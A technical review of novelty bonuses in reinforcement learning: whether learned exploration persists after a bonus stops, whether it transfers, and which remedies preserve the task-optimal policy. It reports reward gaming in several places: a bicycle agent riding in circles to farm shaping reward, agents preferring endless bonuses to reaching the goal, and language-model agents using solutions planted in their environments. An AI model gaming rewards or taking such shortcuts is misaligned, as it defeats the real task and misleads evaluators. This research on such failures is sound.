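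Gradient descent, the usual way of training a network, changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the output. The two weights affect the output equally, so they fall by equal amounts. When B's estimated value reaches zero, which is correct, the shared weight is 1 and B's own weight is −1. But a new unfamiliar-looking room, whose own weight is still 0, has an estimated value of 1, although such rooms no longer give any reward.

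A greedy agent would leave even more of the error in place, because it stops correcting B early. Suppose room A is familiar, so the shared weight doesn't apply to it, and still gives a reward of 1. If each weight moves by a tenth of the error at every visit, the value of B falls by a fifth each time, to 1.6, 1.28, 1.02 and 0.82. The agent then leaves B for A, with the shared weight at about 1.41. If a new unfamiliar-looking room now opens, the agent goes there, because its estimated value of 1.41 is higher than A's, and leaves after two unrewarded visits. It visits each of the next two new rooms once. By then the shared weight has dropped to 0.94, below A's value, so the agent ignores any further new rooms.

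After the bonus stopped, the agent passed up a guaranteed reward to enter three rooms it had never seen. Value it had learned from the bonus had generalised to these rooms, so it was acting on stored estimates rather than a learned drive to seek novelty. The preference wears off because the new rooms give no reward.

This example illustrates a mechanism but is not evidence that real networks behave this way. A real network has far more weights, and none of them has to respond to unfamiliarity itself. A single game frame doesn't show how often the agent has seen it, so to predict the bonus the network would need a memory or some visible feature that tended to accompany it, such as a closed door.

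### Agents whose bonus stopped

In *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL*, Morere and Ramos (2020) tested what happens to a frozen agent. Their agents stored values in tables and learned at a rate of 0.1. They received a bonus of 0 the first time they tried an action in a given state and −1 for every repeat, so novelty was attractive only by comparison. One kind of agent learned a single set of values from the sum of the task reward and the bonus. The other kind learned a separate set for each and added the two only when choosing an action.

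In Cliff Walking, a small grid where a wrong step sends the agent back to the start, Morere and Ramos stopped both the bonus and all learning after 30 episodes. Agents with two sets of values kept performing well, while the returns of agents with one set collapsed. Morere and Ramos explain that the bonus "persists in the estimate of Q", so nobody can tell which part of a value comes from the task. In another run, they switched exploration back on after a ten-episode pause, and both kinds of agent improved at a similar rate.

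They also used Taxi, in which the agent has to pick up a passenger on a five-by-five grid and drop them off elsewhere. Exploration stopped once an agent had scored above 0.1 in five test episodes in a row. Agents with two sets of values reached that target after 111 episodes on average, and those with a single set after 242. Afterwards, the agents with two sets scored 0.08 on average and those with a single set −33.26, with large variation between runs. The only penalty in this task is 0.1 for each wrong pick-up or drop-off, so the agents with a single set were apparently making hundreds of these mistakes per episode.

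The stored penalties probably lowered the value estimates of familiar actions. A frozen agent then turns to actions it has rarely tried, and can't learn that they don't help. The test was harsh, because the penalty for repeats never faded. But the stored values alone were enough to ruin performance. These agents used tables, so they couldn't generalise and had no way to acquire anything like a drive.

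The result is different when learning continues. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained agents on *Montezuma's Revenge* with random network distillation (RND) and steadily lowered the weight of the bonus to zero by halfway through training. Over 20 runs, the agents did well at first, but their scores fell rapidly as the weight approached zero and never recovered, even though the agents trained on the game's points alone throughout the second half.

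The agents got worse at collecting points they had already learned to reach. If value left over from the bonus had been the main problem, their scores should have improved as visits without the bonus reduced it. Presumably the bonus had sustained play through the long stretches between rewards, and the points alone were too rare to do so. Forbes and colleagues conclude that with such a schedule it is hard to make good use of the bonus while preserving the best policy for the task.

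### When the best policy is to keep exploring

A bonus also biases the agent while the bonus is active, because the policy that earns the most combined reward may not earn the most task reward. Whitney and colleagues show this in a 40-by-40 grid with a single goal. They gave each agent 20 episodes of experience from a skilled policy, so the agents didn't need to explore to find the goal. An agent without a bonus quickly learned the best route, but one with a count-based bonus kept exploring. This bias lasts until the bonus has faded, yet Whitney and colleagues note that, in theory, the bonus has to shrink more slowly than 1/n for the agent to be sure of finding the best policy.

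The bias can be severe if reaching the goal ends the episode, since this also ends the bonuses. *Goal Hijacking*, a blog post, compares the value of one distant goal reward with that of an endless stream of small bonuses. Suppose the goal pays R and is T steps away, and every step before it pays a bonus of b with weight β. The two policies are then worth

going to the goal: γᵀR + βb(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

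exploring forever: βb/(1 − γ)

Both earn the same bonuses for the first T steps, so these cancel, and the distance to the goal cancels too. Exploring forever is better whenever

βb/(1 − γ) > R

With β = 0.1, b = 1 and γ = 0.99, the left side, the value of exploring forever, is 10. If the goal gives a reward of 5 and is 100 steps away, going there is worth about 8.2, including the bonuses collected on the way, so an agent that learns perfectly will avoid the goal. If the way there is already familiar and gives no bonus, the reward must be more than 27 for the agent to prefer the goal.

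*Goal Hijacking* suggests a bonus that falls with the visit count, on the grounds that its total would be finite, but the total of the usual 1/√n bonus grows without limit. For a single state, it reaches about 19 over the first 100 visits and about 199 over the first 10,000. The decay still helps because each bonus is smaller than the last. In the example, exploring stops being the better choice once b falls below 0.5, which takes more than four visits to each state. In a world with a million states, that is over four million steps.

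A smaller β is an alternative, but the right value differs from task to task. In *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration*, Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues (2021) tested nine values of β from 0.01 to 100 in a corridor. The agent earns most by reaching a goal partway along and staying there, but a novelty bonus draws it towards the unexplored cells beyond. With ten cells on either side of the goal, the agents learned nothing significant at either end of the range of β.

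### Separate values and separate policies

One remedy is to keep the two kinds of value separate, as RND does with two value heads and Morere and Ramos did with two tables. *The many faces of optimism* notes that setting the bonus's weight to zero then stops exploration at once, provided the agent chooses actions directly from its values. The RND agent, however, also has a policy network trained on both kinds of reward, and setting the weight to zero changes that network's policy only through further training.

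Separate value functions also don't reduce the bias while the bonus is on, because the agent still acts on their sum. Whitney and colleagues tested an agent with separate value functions and a single policy, and it never did better than an agent with an ordinary bonus.

They therefore trained two policies. The task policy learns only from task reward, and the exploration policy learns only from the bonus, which the program recomputes at each update to keep it current. During training, the agent multiplies the two policies' probabilities for each action and chooses actions in proportion to the products. If the task policy gives left and right 0.6 and 0.4, and the exploration policy gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the products are 0.06 and 0.36, so the agent goes right 86 per cent of the time. When exploration is over, the designer uses the task policy alone.

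Whitney and colleagues compared this method with an ordinary bonus on four simulated control tasks and on harder versions of the same tasks with rare rewards. Adding an ordinary bonus to a standard learning algorithm made performance much worse on two of the original tasks and made little difference on the other two. On the harder versions, the bonus improved performance on two tasks and reduced it on two. The agent with two policies did at least as well as the standard algorithm on all eight. In a corridor with a tiny goal close to the start, the standard algorithm found the goal sooner through random movements.

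Schäfer and colleagues had more mixed results with a similar method. Their exploration policy learns from the combined reward, and a second policy learns from the recorded steps using task reward alone. On some tasks the method needed up to 40 per cent fewer episodes than the best ordinary agent. But on a 20 by 20 grid in Deep Sea, adding a second policy lowered one agent's average return from 0.74 to 0.42. In the longest of their own corridors that had cells beyond the goal, a second policy raised another agent's return from 0.64 to 0.97. A variant based on DQN failed in almost every corridor.

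They blame the failures on distribution shift. The task policy learns from data the exploration policy collected, so it may have little data on the situations its own actions would lead to. Penalising divergence between the two policies made the results steadier. Using separate policies keeps stored novelty value out of the final agent, but makes it harder to learn the task from the exploration policy's data.

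### Bonuses that cancel out

Another remedy is to design the bonus so that it can't change which policy is best. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) cites the example of a simulated bicycle that received extra reward for moving towards a goal. It learned to ride in small circles because it earned reward when moving towards the goal and lost none when moving away.

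Potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999, prevents this. The designer gives every state s a potential Φ(s), such as its closeness to the goal, and pays for each step

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ignoring discounting, a step from a potential of 2 to one of 5 pays 3, and the step back costs 3, so a circle earns nothing. With discounting, the intermediate terms still cancel. Over three steps,

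F₀ + γF₁ + γ²F₂ = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

As the number of steps grows, the factor in front of the last potential approaches zero, leaving only −Φ(s₀). The agent can't influence that term, because it is already in s₀ when it chooses an action. The true values of all actions in a state therefore shift by the same amount, so their order doesn't change.

Eric Wiewiora showed in 2003 that potential-based shaping is equivalent to choosing the starting values of the estimates, so it has the same effect as an optimistic agent's high starting values. The shaping leaves no bias once the agent has finished learning, but if the designer stops its learning early, the agent may still act on estimates that the potential has distorted.

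Novelty bonuses don't have this form. They depend on everything the agent has seen, and when an episode ends, a term remains for the final state, which the agent can influence. The 2024 paper solves this by giving the bonuses as usual and subtracting them all on the last step of the episode. This worked in small grid worlds. But because the agent discounts later rewards, the final deduction has to be larger than the bonuses it cancels. With γ = 0.99 and an episode of 1,000 steps, it is about 23,000 times their discounted total.

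When Forbes and colleagues tried this on *Montezuma's Revenge* in 2025, the agent never scored a point, though they ran each version only once. Taking each bonus back one step later avoided the explosion, but those agents still scored significantly lower than agents with plain RND, probably because a bonus that is lost almost immediately gives the agent little guidance.

The 2025 paper's method changes the bonus only where it would make an action look better or worse than the task reward alone justifies. The proof assumes accurate value estimates, which an agent doesn't have early in training. A version that phases in the correction did significantly better than plain RND over 20 runs. Unlike the agents whose bonus faded to zero, these agents kept receiving bonuses until the end.

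*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) bases the potential on the agent's whole history, for example on the number of different states it has visited so far. The paper proves that if such a potential never falls and has an upper limit, an agent that has finished learning can't increase its shaped reward by accepting less task reward. This is because the potential must eventually settle. If it settles at 100 with γ = 0.99, the bonus at every further step is 0.99 × 100 − 100 = −1, whatever the agent does. The bonus then no longer favours any action, so the designer doesn't need to switch it off.

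### A constraint on task reward

In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) leave the bonus unchanged and restrict the policy. Their method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), looks for the policy with the highest combined task and novelty reward among those that earn the maximum possible task reward. The bonus can then affect only the choice between policies that are equally good at the task.

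Nobody knows in advance how much task reward the best policy earns, so EIPO trains a second policy on task reward alone and uses it as a stand-in. The main policy learns from

(1 + α) × task reward + novelty bonus

If the main policy earns less task reward than the stand-in, α rises in proportion to the gap, and if it earns more, α falls. With a step size of 0.01, a return of 6 for the main policy and 10 for the stand-in would raise α by 0.04. The two policies take turns collecting experience, and each also learns from the other's experience, which works only if they stay fairly similar.

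Chen and colleagues first tested EIPO on a small map with a reward at the top and a corridor at the bottom. In every episode, dots appeared at random places in the corridor, so the corridor always looked new. An agent with an ordinary RND bonus got stuck there and did worse than an agent with no bonus. EIPO did better than both. Its α fell for about the first half-million steps, while the agent was exploring, and rose once the agent had found the reward.

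The researchers then ran each method at least five times on each of 61 Atari games and estimated the probability that a run of one method would outscore a run of another. The probability was 0.49 for plain RND against no bonus, so the bonus helped about as often as it hurt. It was 0.65 for EIPO against no bonus, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.62 to 0.67. These figures measure how often a method wins, not by how much. EIPO also did better than RND on a handful of games where the researchers had tuned the bonus weight separately for each game.

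EIPO had a 0.59 probability of beating an RND agent whose bonus shrank on a fixed schedule. A fixed schedule doesn't suit every game. In *Carnival*, for example, α fell late in training and the score then jumped, so the agent apparently needed more exploration at the end.

On the games where RND beats having no bonus, the shrinking bonus averaged 384 relative to the agent without one, almost the same as a constant bonus. This doesn't necessarily contradict the collapse that Forbes and colleagues saw in *Montezuma's Revenge*, because Chen and colleagues lowered the bonus's weight to a preset minimum, on a different schedule, and their confidence interval runs from 84 to 753. EIPO averaged 436 on these games, with an equally wide interval, so it may be no better than RND there. Its advantage is clearer on games where an ordinary bonus does harm.

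EIPO is not proven to preserve the best policy in practice, because it replaces the unknown best return with the return of a policy still in training. Its gains were also less consistent with a bonus for prediction error than with RND. Chen and colleagues suggest that its settings may depend on the bonus, in which case the designer would still have to do some tuning.

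## Whether exploratory behaviour survives and transfers

Removing old bonuses from the value estimates leaves the policy in place, and through it the agent may have learned to open every door or try corridors in turn. In many agents the policy is a separate network, so these behaviours could outlast the values that produced them. Their success in a new environment depends partly on whether the network can detect what is new there.

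### What a policy can represent about novelty

While the bonus is on, a separate program keeps the visit counts or measures the distillation error. These figures affect the reward, but the policy does not receive them as inputs. Once the bonus stops, the policy can respond to novelty only if its own network can detect it.

A network without memory chooses its actions from the current observation alone, so if a room looks the same on the first visit and the hundredth, the network's action probabilities are the same both times. In the building where it trained, its weights may reflect which rooms still gave a bonus. In a new building, it can only pursue features that were associated with novelty in training, such as keys and closed doors, and it will approach a door it has just used as readily as an identical one it hasn't used.

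A network with memory carries an internal state from step to step and can use it to record where it has been. Suppose a hall has ten doors, each leading to a small room and back. A policy without memory can do no better than choose a door at random each time, and needs about 29 tries on average to see all the rooms. A policy that remembers its choices needs ten. Designers usually clear the state when an episode ends, so the network can track what is new within an episode but not across episodes.

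*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) compares six kinds of network, one of them without memory, each trained with and without an episodic bonus. In one task, the agent must find an invisible path across a grid. A wrong step sends it back to the start, but the path stays the same throughout the episode, so remembering failed steps helps. In another task, the agent must look at an object near the start and pick the matching branch at a distant junction, where guessing succeeds half the time. The table gives average success rates (%) over ten runs for agents without a bonus and agents with E3B, which rewards features hardly covered so far in the episode.

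| Network | Hidden path, no bonus | Hidden path, E3B | Object, no bonus | Object, E3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GatedDeltaNet | 17 | 63 | 76 | 97 |
| RetNet | 16 | 56 | 49 | 91 |
| Mamba-2 | 20 | 34 | 86 | 76 |
| GRU | 14 | 18 | 50 | 92 |
| LSTM | 14 | 17 | 50 | 98 |
| No memory | 6 | 0 | 35 | 50 |

On the hidden path task, the bonus helped a lot only when the network could remember a long series of steps, and it made the network without memory worse. On the object task, where the agent has to remember only one thing, the bonus raised three networks from chance to above 90 per cent. The bonus made almost no difference on a third task, where the agent recites a dictated sequence and has nothing to explore.

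These success rates don't directly show that a network tracked novelty. The researchers also kept the bonus on until the end of training. This matters most in a version of the hidden path with a small penalty for each wrong step. Without a bonus, every network learned to stay on known safe squares and never succeeded. Either of the two bonuses restored the best networks to their earlier level, even though one of them offset less than a third of the penalty. Nobody knows whether those agents would have gone back to the safe squares if the bonus had stopped.

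*Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (2023) tested transfer more directly. It trained policies with a recurrent memory on between 200 and 5,000 computer-generated levels of three games, using an intrinsic reward for spreading their visits as widely as possible. The policies came close to a hand-designed exploration strategy on the training levels and explored almost as well on new ones. Agents trained on the games' own rewards had a larger drop in performance on new levels. This is plausible, since going down every corridor works in any maze, whereas the route to a particular goal changes from maze to maze.

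In *Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals* (2026), an agent that operates graphical interfaces earns a reward whenever its action runs program code that no earlier action has run. The record of code already run carries over between episodes, so the agent can't tell from the current screen what would still count as new. The method therefore trains a memory together with the policy.

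### Exploring new environments without a bonus

Parisi, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *Interesting Object, Curious Agent*, trained agents on bonuses alone and then moved them to new environments. Their method, Change-Based Exploration Transfer (C-BET), rewards rare states and rare changes to the surroundings:

bonus = 1/(N(s′) + N(c))

N(s′) is the visit count of the new state, and N(c) counts how often the same change has happened. A change is the difference between the panoramic views before and after the action. Suppose the agent reaches a state for the first time, so N(s′) = 1. If it got there by an ordinary move whose change has a count of 99, it earns 1/100. If it got there by picking up a key for the first time, it earns 1/2.

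Without a task reward, the agent would have nothing to learn from once the bonus faded to zero, so the counts need resetting. Resetting them at the start of every episode can leave some states unvisited. Suppose the agent can go from its starting point either to D, a dead end, or to B, from which it can move back and forth to C. It would earn more from B and C together than from D in every episode, so it would never visit D. Parisi and colleagues therefore reset the counts at random moments, with a probability of at most 1 − γ per step. For γ = 0.99, that is on average once every 100 steps or less often.

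The C-BET study pre-trained each policy in three MiniGrid environments in rotation, which together contained several rooms, locked and unlocked doors, keys, balls and boxes. It then tested each policy in ten environments, seven of them new, for 100 episodes per environment, with no bonus or further learning. The C-BET policy handled objects more than any other policy and reached the goal most often. It had some success in all ten environments, including mazes with keys inside boxes, an arrangement absent from training.

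A policy trained on plain visit counts transferred only partly. It reached the goal mainly in familiar environments. In unfamiliar mazes, it handled many objects but seldom succeeded. Policies trained on random network distillation, prediction error, or a related bonus called RIDE acted almost at random.

The agents then learned each task from its own reward, with the exploratory policy added as a fixed influence:

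action probabilities = softmax(task scores + exploration scores)

Softmax turns the summed scores into probabilities, and training updates only the task scores. C-BET again did best, and its pre-trained policy was the only one that could solve a chain of six rooms. The plain-count method could solve it when learning from scratch, but not after pre-training. For distillation, prediction error and RIDE, pre-training made later learning worse in all but the easiest environments. The agents that learned from scratch received the bonus as well as the task reward, so this comparison reflects both the loss of the bonus and the effect of the pre-trained policy.

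Parisi and colleagues blame the failures on the simplicity of MiniGrid, whose rules the prediction models learned so fast that the bonus disappeared before the policies had learned to explore. If so, these results are weak evidence about whether habits learned from distillation transfer, because the agents may have learned few such habits.

C-BET's success also has more than one explanation. The researchers wanted their agent to find certain kinds of object interesting wherever it meets them, as people still feel drawn to a doorbell after pressing hundreds. A policy can do that by recognising keys and doors, without any record of what it has already tried. The interaction score can't reliably distinguish such a policy from one that keeps track of what it has tried. It counts only distinct changes, so repeatedly picking up and dropping one key in the same cell counts as two, but an agent that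 went to every key it saw would still score well.

Parisi and colleagues repeated the experiment in Habitat, a simulator with photorealistic rooms. They pre-trained in one apartment and tested in seven other scenes, again without a bonus or further learning. Lighting, colours, furniture and layout differed between scenes, and the agent saw only small images. C-BET visited more than twice as many places as any other method, and in many scenes the other pre-trained policies covered less ground than a random policy. The agent can only move and turn in this test, with no key to pick up, so the policy must have learned something general about getting around rooms.

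Both tests show that exploratory behaviour can transfer, but not that it survives further training, because the researchers held the exploratory part fixed so that the agent wouldn't forget it. Suppose this part scores picking up a key 2 points higher than the only alternative. Before training changes the task scores, the agent picks up the key 88 per cent of the time. If keys are useless in this task, training can add a penalty of 4 to the task score for picking them up, and the probability falls to 12 per cent. The exploration scores haven't changed, and the next task starts with new task scores, so the probability returns to 88 per cent.

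### When training continues

In *Is Curiosity All You Need?*, Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2021) studied what happens to exploratory behaviour when nothing is done to preserve it. They trained a simulated robot arm with two cubes for 100,000 episodes, using prediction error as the only reward. The arm soon began pushing the cubes. After about 15,000 episodes it interacted more with the red one, and after 25,000 it could lift a cube reliably. From about 40,000 it carried cubes outside the workspace, at 70,000 it was balancing them on their edges and corners, and after 80,000 it began moving both at once.

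Each behaviour lasted for a while, but once the agent's model could predict the results of an action, that action earned little reward and training shifted the policy to another behaviour. Some skills survived as parts of later ones, since an arm has to lift a cube to carry it. To keep the others, Groth and colleagues saved copies of the policy during training. A new agent that could use these copies as fixed skills learned about as well as one with a hand-designed series of practice tasks.

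This timeline describes one run, but it shows that a policy can quickly lose exploratory behaviour when other behaviour is rewarded instead. However, the novelty bonus never stopped in this experiment, so new rewards were always pushing the policy to change its old behaviour. That pressure might be weaker after a bonus ends, especially in situations that rarely arise in the task.

Even so, a network can lose a habit even when no reward discourages it. In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) gave a simulated robot a task with four stages, including hammering in a nail and pushing an object around a wall. The robot's policy could already do the last two stages. While it learned the first two, changes to the shared weights destroyed the skills it would need later, and it did no better than a robot trained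 from scratch. With an added penalty for departing from the old behaviour in the later stages, the robot completed all four stages 80 per cent of the time.

The same problem appeared in *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agents first practised from the seventh room onwards and then played the whole game. Those with the penalty did better than those without it, and the gap opened after about 20 million steps, when the agents began to reach the seventh room. The distillation bonus stayed on throughout, and the skills that faded were still useful. So if an agent stops exploring some time after its bonus ends, training on other situations may have overwritten the habit, even if the habit didn't depend on the bonus.

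### Fine-tuning after reward-free pre-training

Researchers often train an agent on intrinsic reward alone, then fine-tune it by training the same network on a task reward. *URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark for this procedure that includes eight kinds of intrinsic reward, among them distillation and disagreement. Agents first spent up to two million steps learning to control a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot or a robot arm. The intrinsic reward then stopped, and each agent had 100,000 steps to learn a task such as running or reaching a target. The researchers emptied the replay buffer at the switch so that stored bonuses could not affect later training. For comparison, other agents started from random weights and trained on the task for the same number of steps.

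Laskin and colleagues scored each agent as a percentage of what a standard agent achieves after two million steps on the task. The best pre-trained agents reached 40 to 70 per cent. When agents received exact positions and speeds, those that started from random weights did about as well as most of the pre-trained ones. When they saw only camera images, pre-training clearly helped, which suggests that much of what carried over was an ability to interpret the images. More pre-training made no difference or did harm in 9 of 18 comparisons.

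Ratzlaff, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Generative Modeling for Efficient Exploration*, had better results with much less pre-training. They trained exploration policies for 10,000 steps in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and used them as the starting point for learning to run. Agents pre-trained with any of the four intrinsic rewards they tried did better than the standard agent, and with their own reward, the benefit grew as pre-training increased from 2,000 to 10,000 steps. In the main comparison, the exploration policy also collected the first 10,000 steps of data for the new task, which could explain part of the gain, but the pre-trained agents kept their lead when the researchers left that stage out.

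In both studies, the researchers stopped the bonus, continued training and included a control group that never received it, but they measured only the task score. A pre-trained walker may quickly learn to run because it can already balance, whether or not it still seeks unfamiliar states. A low score is just as hard to interpret, because the agent may have forgotten everything useful or may still be exploring when it should be running.

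Other researchers found fine-tuning unreliable. *Behavior From the Void* (2021) warns that fine-tuning a whole pre-trained network can make it forget what it learned, and suggests resetting the parts that choose actions and estimate values when the task reward has a very different scale from the intrinsic reward. *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) compared fine-tuning an exploration policy with keeping it unchanged and using it to supply exploratory actions while a new policy learned the task. The unchanged policy helped more reliably, as one might expect from C-BET.

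### Language models trained to explore

A language-model agent has a kind of memory, because its input usually includes its earlier actions and their results. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained such agents in three text-based environments involving household chores, science experiments and crafting. For each environment, they listed checkpoints, such as places, important objects and things the agent can do with them. The exploration reward is the share of checkpoints the agent finds while it has no task, so finding 12 out of 40 earns 0.3. Finding a checkpoint again adds nothing, so the reward resembles an episodic novelty bonus, but it covers only discoveries on the designers' list.

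The table gives the average percentage of tasks that two small open models completed, either directly or after a phase of free exploration.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, direct | Qwen2.5-7B, exploring first | Qwen3-4B, direct | Qwen3-4B, exploring first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9 | 24.2 | 23.4 | 21.2 |
| Exploration reward only | 39.0 | 43.1 | 48.7 | 52.1 |
| Task reward only | 68.4 | 67.4 | 73.9 | 73.5 |
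| Both, alternating | 70.9 | 73.1 | 77.2 | 79.5 |

Training on the exploration reward alone raised direct success by 14 points for one model and 25 for the other, even though these agents had never earned a task reward and had no chance to explore before attempting the task. Ye and colleagues suggest that the agents understood the environments better. But the agents had also practised in the same kinds of environment, and could have learned which commands work and where to find plates. Separating the effect of this practice from a habit of exploring would require a control group with equal practice and an unrelated reward.

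The failed attempts suggest a habit more strongly. Agents trained on task reward alone repeated an earlier action 63 per cent of the time and never recovered from an error, while those trained on both rewards repeated an earlier action 25 per cent of the time and recovered in 20 per cent of cases. The agents trained on both rewards apparently learned to try something else when an action failed, though the two groups may have failed at different tasks.

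Ye and colleagues didn't continue training after the exploration reward ended, but their results suggest how task training might affect exploration. When asked to explore freely, the untrained Qwen3-4B found 28.5 per cent of the checkpoints and the untrained Qwen2.5-7B found 22.2 per cent. After training on task reward alone, the figures were 18.8 and 12.6 per cent. The original models hadn't learned to explore from the exploration reward, but a similar decline could follow the end of an exploration bonus in models that had.

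An agent can also find something new and do nothing with it. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions in the environments of language-model agents working on computer tasks. In two of the three benchmarks, the solution was a file in the agent's working folder. In the third, the help text described a command that returned it. The researchers recorded how often the agents came across the solution and how often they opened or ran it.

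| Benchmark | Came across the solution | Opened or ran it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld (everyday tasks in apps) | over 90% | at most 6.3% |

Engländer and colleagues used another model to review the agents' reasoning in runs where they left the solution alone. The reasoning usually didn't mention the solution, and they found no case of an agent rejecting it out of suspicion, so there is little sign that the agents suspected a trap or refused to cheat. Agents used the solution more when they reasoned more. With one model, use of the solution on Terminal-Bench rose from 11 per cent at the lowest reasoning setting to 37 per cent at the highest. An extra editing tool improved the agents' scores but made them less likely to look at what they had found.

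Training on a narrow set of tasks had a similar drawback. A model trained on AppWorld's own tasks solved 44.2 per cent of them on a single attempt, compared with 34.5 per cent for a model trained on a wider range of command-line tasks. However, it used the planted solution in 3.7 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the model with wider training, and it solved fewer tasks when each model had ten attempts per task. The researchers also tried three kinds of training meant to make agents use unexpected information, and none worked.

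The study shows that coverage is an incomplete measure of curiosity, because an agent can pass through many new states without looking into any of them. It isn't evidence that a learned habit fails to survive, because none of these agents had trained on a novelty bonus. The models in the study date from 2025, and stronger ones may do better. In Ye and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.5 found 89.5 per cent of the checkpoints without receiving any of their training.

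### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have removed a novelty bonus, continued training on task reward, and then compared the agents' novelty-seeking in new settings with that of agents that never had a bonus. Balloch, Riedl and colleagues (2024) did test transfer in *Is Exploration All You Need?*, training agents with eleven exploration methods and then changing the environment, for example by changing which key opens a door. Methods that explicitly reward diversity or add randomness helped most consistently. But the agents kept their exploration methods after the change, so the results don't show whether novelty-seeking continues once a bonus is removed.

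Designers have had little practical reason to run the full experiment because they mostly want a high task score. *Offline Retraining for Online RL* (2023) found that the distillation bonus had not faded to zero by the end of training on two robot tasks. To address this, it trains a separate policy on the collected data without the bonus, which improves the score and replaces the exploratory policy. *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (2026) includes agents trained from scratch as a control, but it compares how fast the agents learn a task.

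An experiment to test whether novelty-seeking outlasts the bonus would need two groups of agents with the same network and the same tasks, only one of which receives the bonus. Agents with a bonus see more of the world, so the control group should learn from similar experience, perhaps from recordings of the other group's steps with the bonus removed from the rewards. The experiment would then stop the bonus, empty the replay buffer and train both groups on task reward alone. The tasks in this phase should be ones where exploring neither helps nor hurts, since task reward can itself teach an agent to explore.

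The designer would periodically copy the agents, switch off learning in the copies, and test them in buildings they had never seen. Each test could start the agent in one of two rooms that look alike, chosen at random, and then let it choose between them. Because the starting room is random, no visible feature would indicate which room is new, and a policy without memory would choose the new room half the time. If the bonus group chose the new room in 80 per cent of tests just after the bonus stopped and 65 per cent after a million further steps, while the control group stayed at 50 per cent, half of the original preference would have survived.

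Another test could offer a familiar key and an unfamiliar object unlike anything in training. An agent that had learned to pursue keys would take the key, while one that tracked what it had already seen would be more likely to go to the new object. Letting some copies of the agent keep learning during the test would help to detect stored value, which should fade after a few unrewarded visits. The designer could also place a small task reward in the familiar room and increase it until the agent stopped choosing the new room, to measure how much reward the agent gives up for novelty.

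If the preference disappeared, the designer could briefly restore the bonus. If agents previously trained with it then regained the preference faster than the control group acquired it, that would suggest that later training had suppressed the habit without erasing it.

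## Novelty sought as a means or for its own sake

An agent that explores only to find something better has no reason to continue once nothing better is left to find. This suggests a test for any explorer, whether or not it ever received a novelty bonus, which is to remove every way in which exploring could improve the outcome and see whether the agent stops exploring.

Suppose an agent plays several rounds of a game and already knows how to get a prize of 2 in each round. It believes that a round spent exploring has a one-in-three chance of finding a prize of 4, which it could collect in that round and every later one, and otherwise earns nothing. With four rounds left, exploring first earns an average of (1/3 × 16) + (2/3 × 6), or about 9.3, while the known prize earns 8. With one round left, exploring earns an average of 1.3, while the known prize earns 2. If the agent already has a prize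 of 4 and knows that none is larger, exploring lowers its earnings no matter how many rounds remain.

The test can mislead in both directions. An agent that seeks novelty only as a means may keep exploring because it doesn't know that it has found the best prize, because it has forgotten the way back, or because of stored value that further unrewarded visits would remove. An agent that seeks novelty for its own sake may stop if exploring means giving up too much task reward. The most informative cases are those where exploring is useless, the explorer knows this, and it gives up little by exploring.

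### Exploration learned from task reward alone

An agent can learn to explore without a novelty bonus if exploring early in a task helps it get more reward later. The usual method is meta-reinforcement learning, in which an agent with memory trains on many related tasks until it can adapt to a new one without changing its weights. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, tested which conditions an agent needs to learn to explore this way.

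Their agent was a language model with 3 billion parameters. It read its recent actions, observations and rewards, and used a form of Q-learning to learn to estimate the value of each next action. In one task it chose among three slot machines with fixed but unknown chances of paying out. After every round, the program replaced the machines with probability 1/n, so each set lasted n rounds on average. The other task was Frozen Lake, a small grid where the agent has to reach a goal without falling into a hole and earns more for getting there in fewer steps. The map also changed every n rounds on average. Scores in the table are scaled so that random action earns 0 and an agent that already knows the solution earns 1.

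| Average rounds before the task changes (n) | Slot machines | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.04 | −0.05 |

With n = 30, the agent did better on the slot machines than Thompson sampling, which scored 0.61. That standard method draws a plausible payout for each machine, given the results so far, and plays the machine with the highest draw. Cutting the agent's memory from 64 tokens (the units such a model reads) to 32 lowered its slot-machine score from 0.55 to −0.05. On Frozen Lake, where each round takes longer, cutting the memory from 1,024 tokens to 256 lowered the score from 0.67 to 0.12.

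Rentschler and Roberts conclude that exploration disappears if either the recurring task or the memory is missing. Their results support a weaker claim, because they measure exploration mainly by reward. When new machines arrive every round, Thompson sampling also scores about zero, since nothing learned from one set helps with the next. An agent that had stopped exploring would therefore get the same score as one that explored without benefit.

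The agent also explored the slot machines when training counted only the current round's reward, so it could not have learned to explore from the later benefits. Its choices varied at first and became more predictable as it gained experience. The researchers suggest that the network's value estimates shift irregularly with the contents of its memory, much as if they were drawn at random, so the agent imitates Thompson sampling by accident. If they are right, some of this exploration is a side effect of uncertainty and stops only because the uncertainty goes away. On Frozen Lake, ignoring later rounds lowered the score from 0.67 to 0.41, so exploration there does seem to depend partly on its later benefits.

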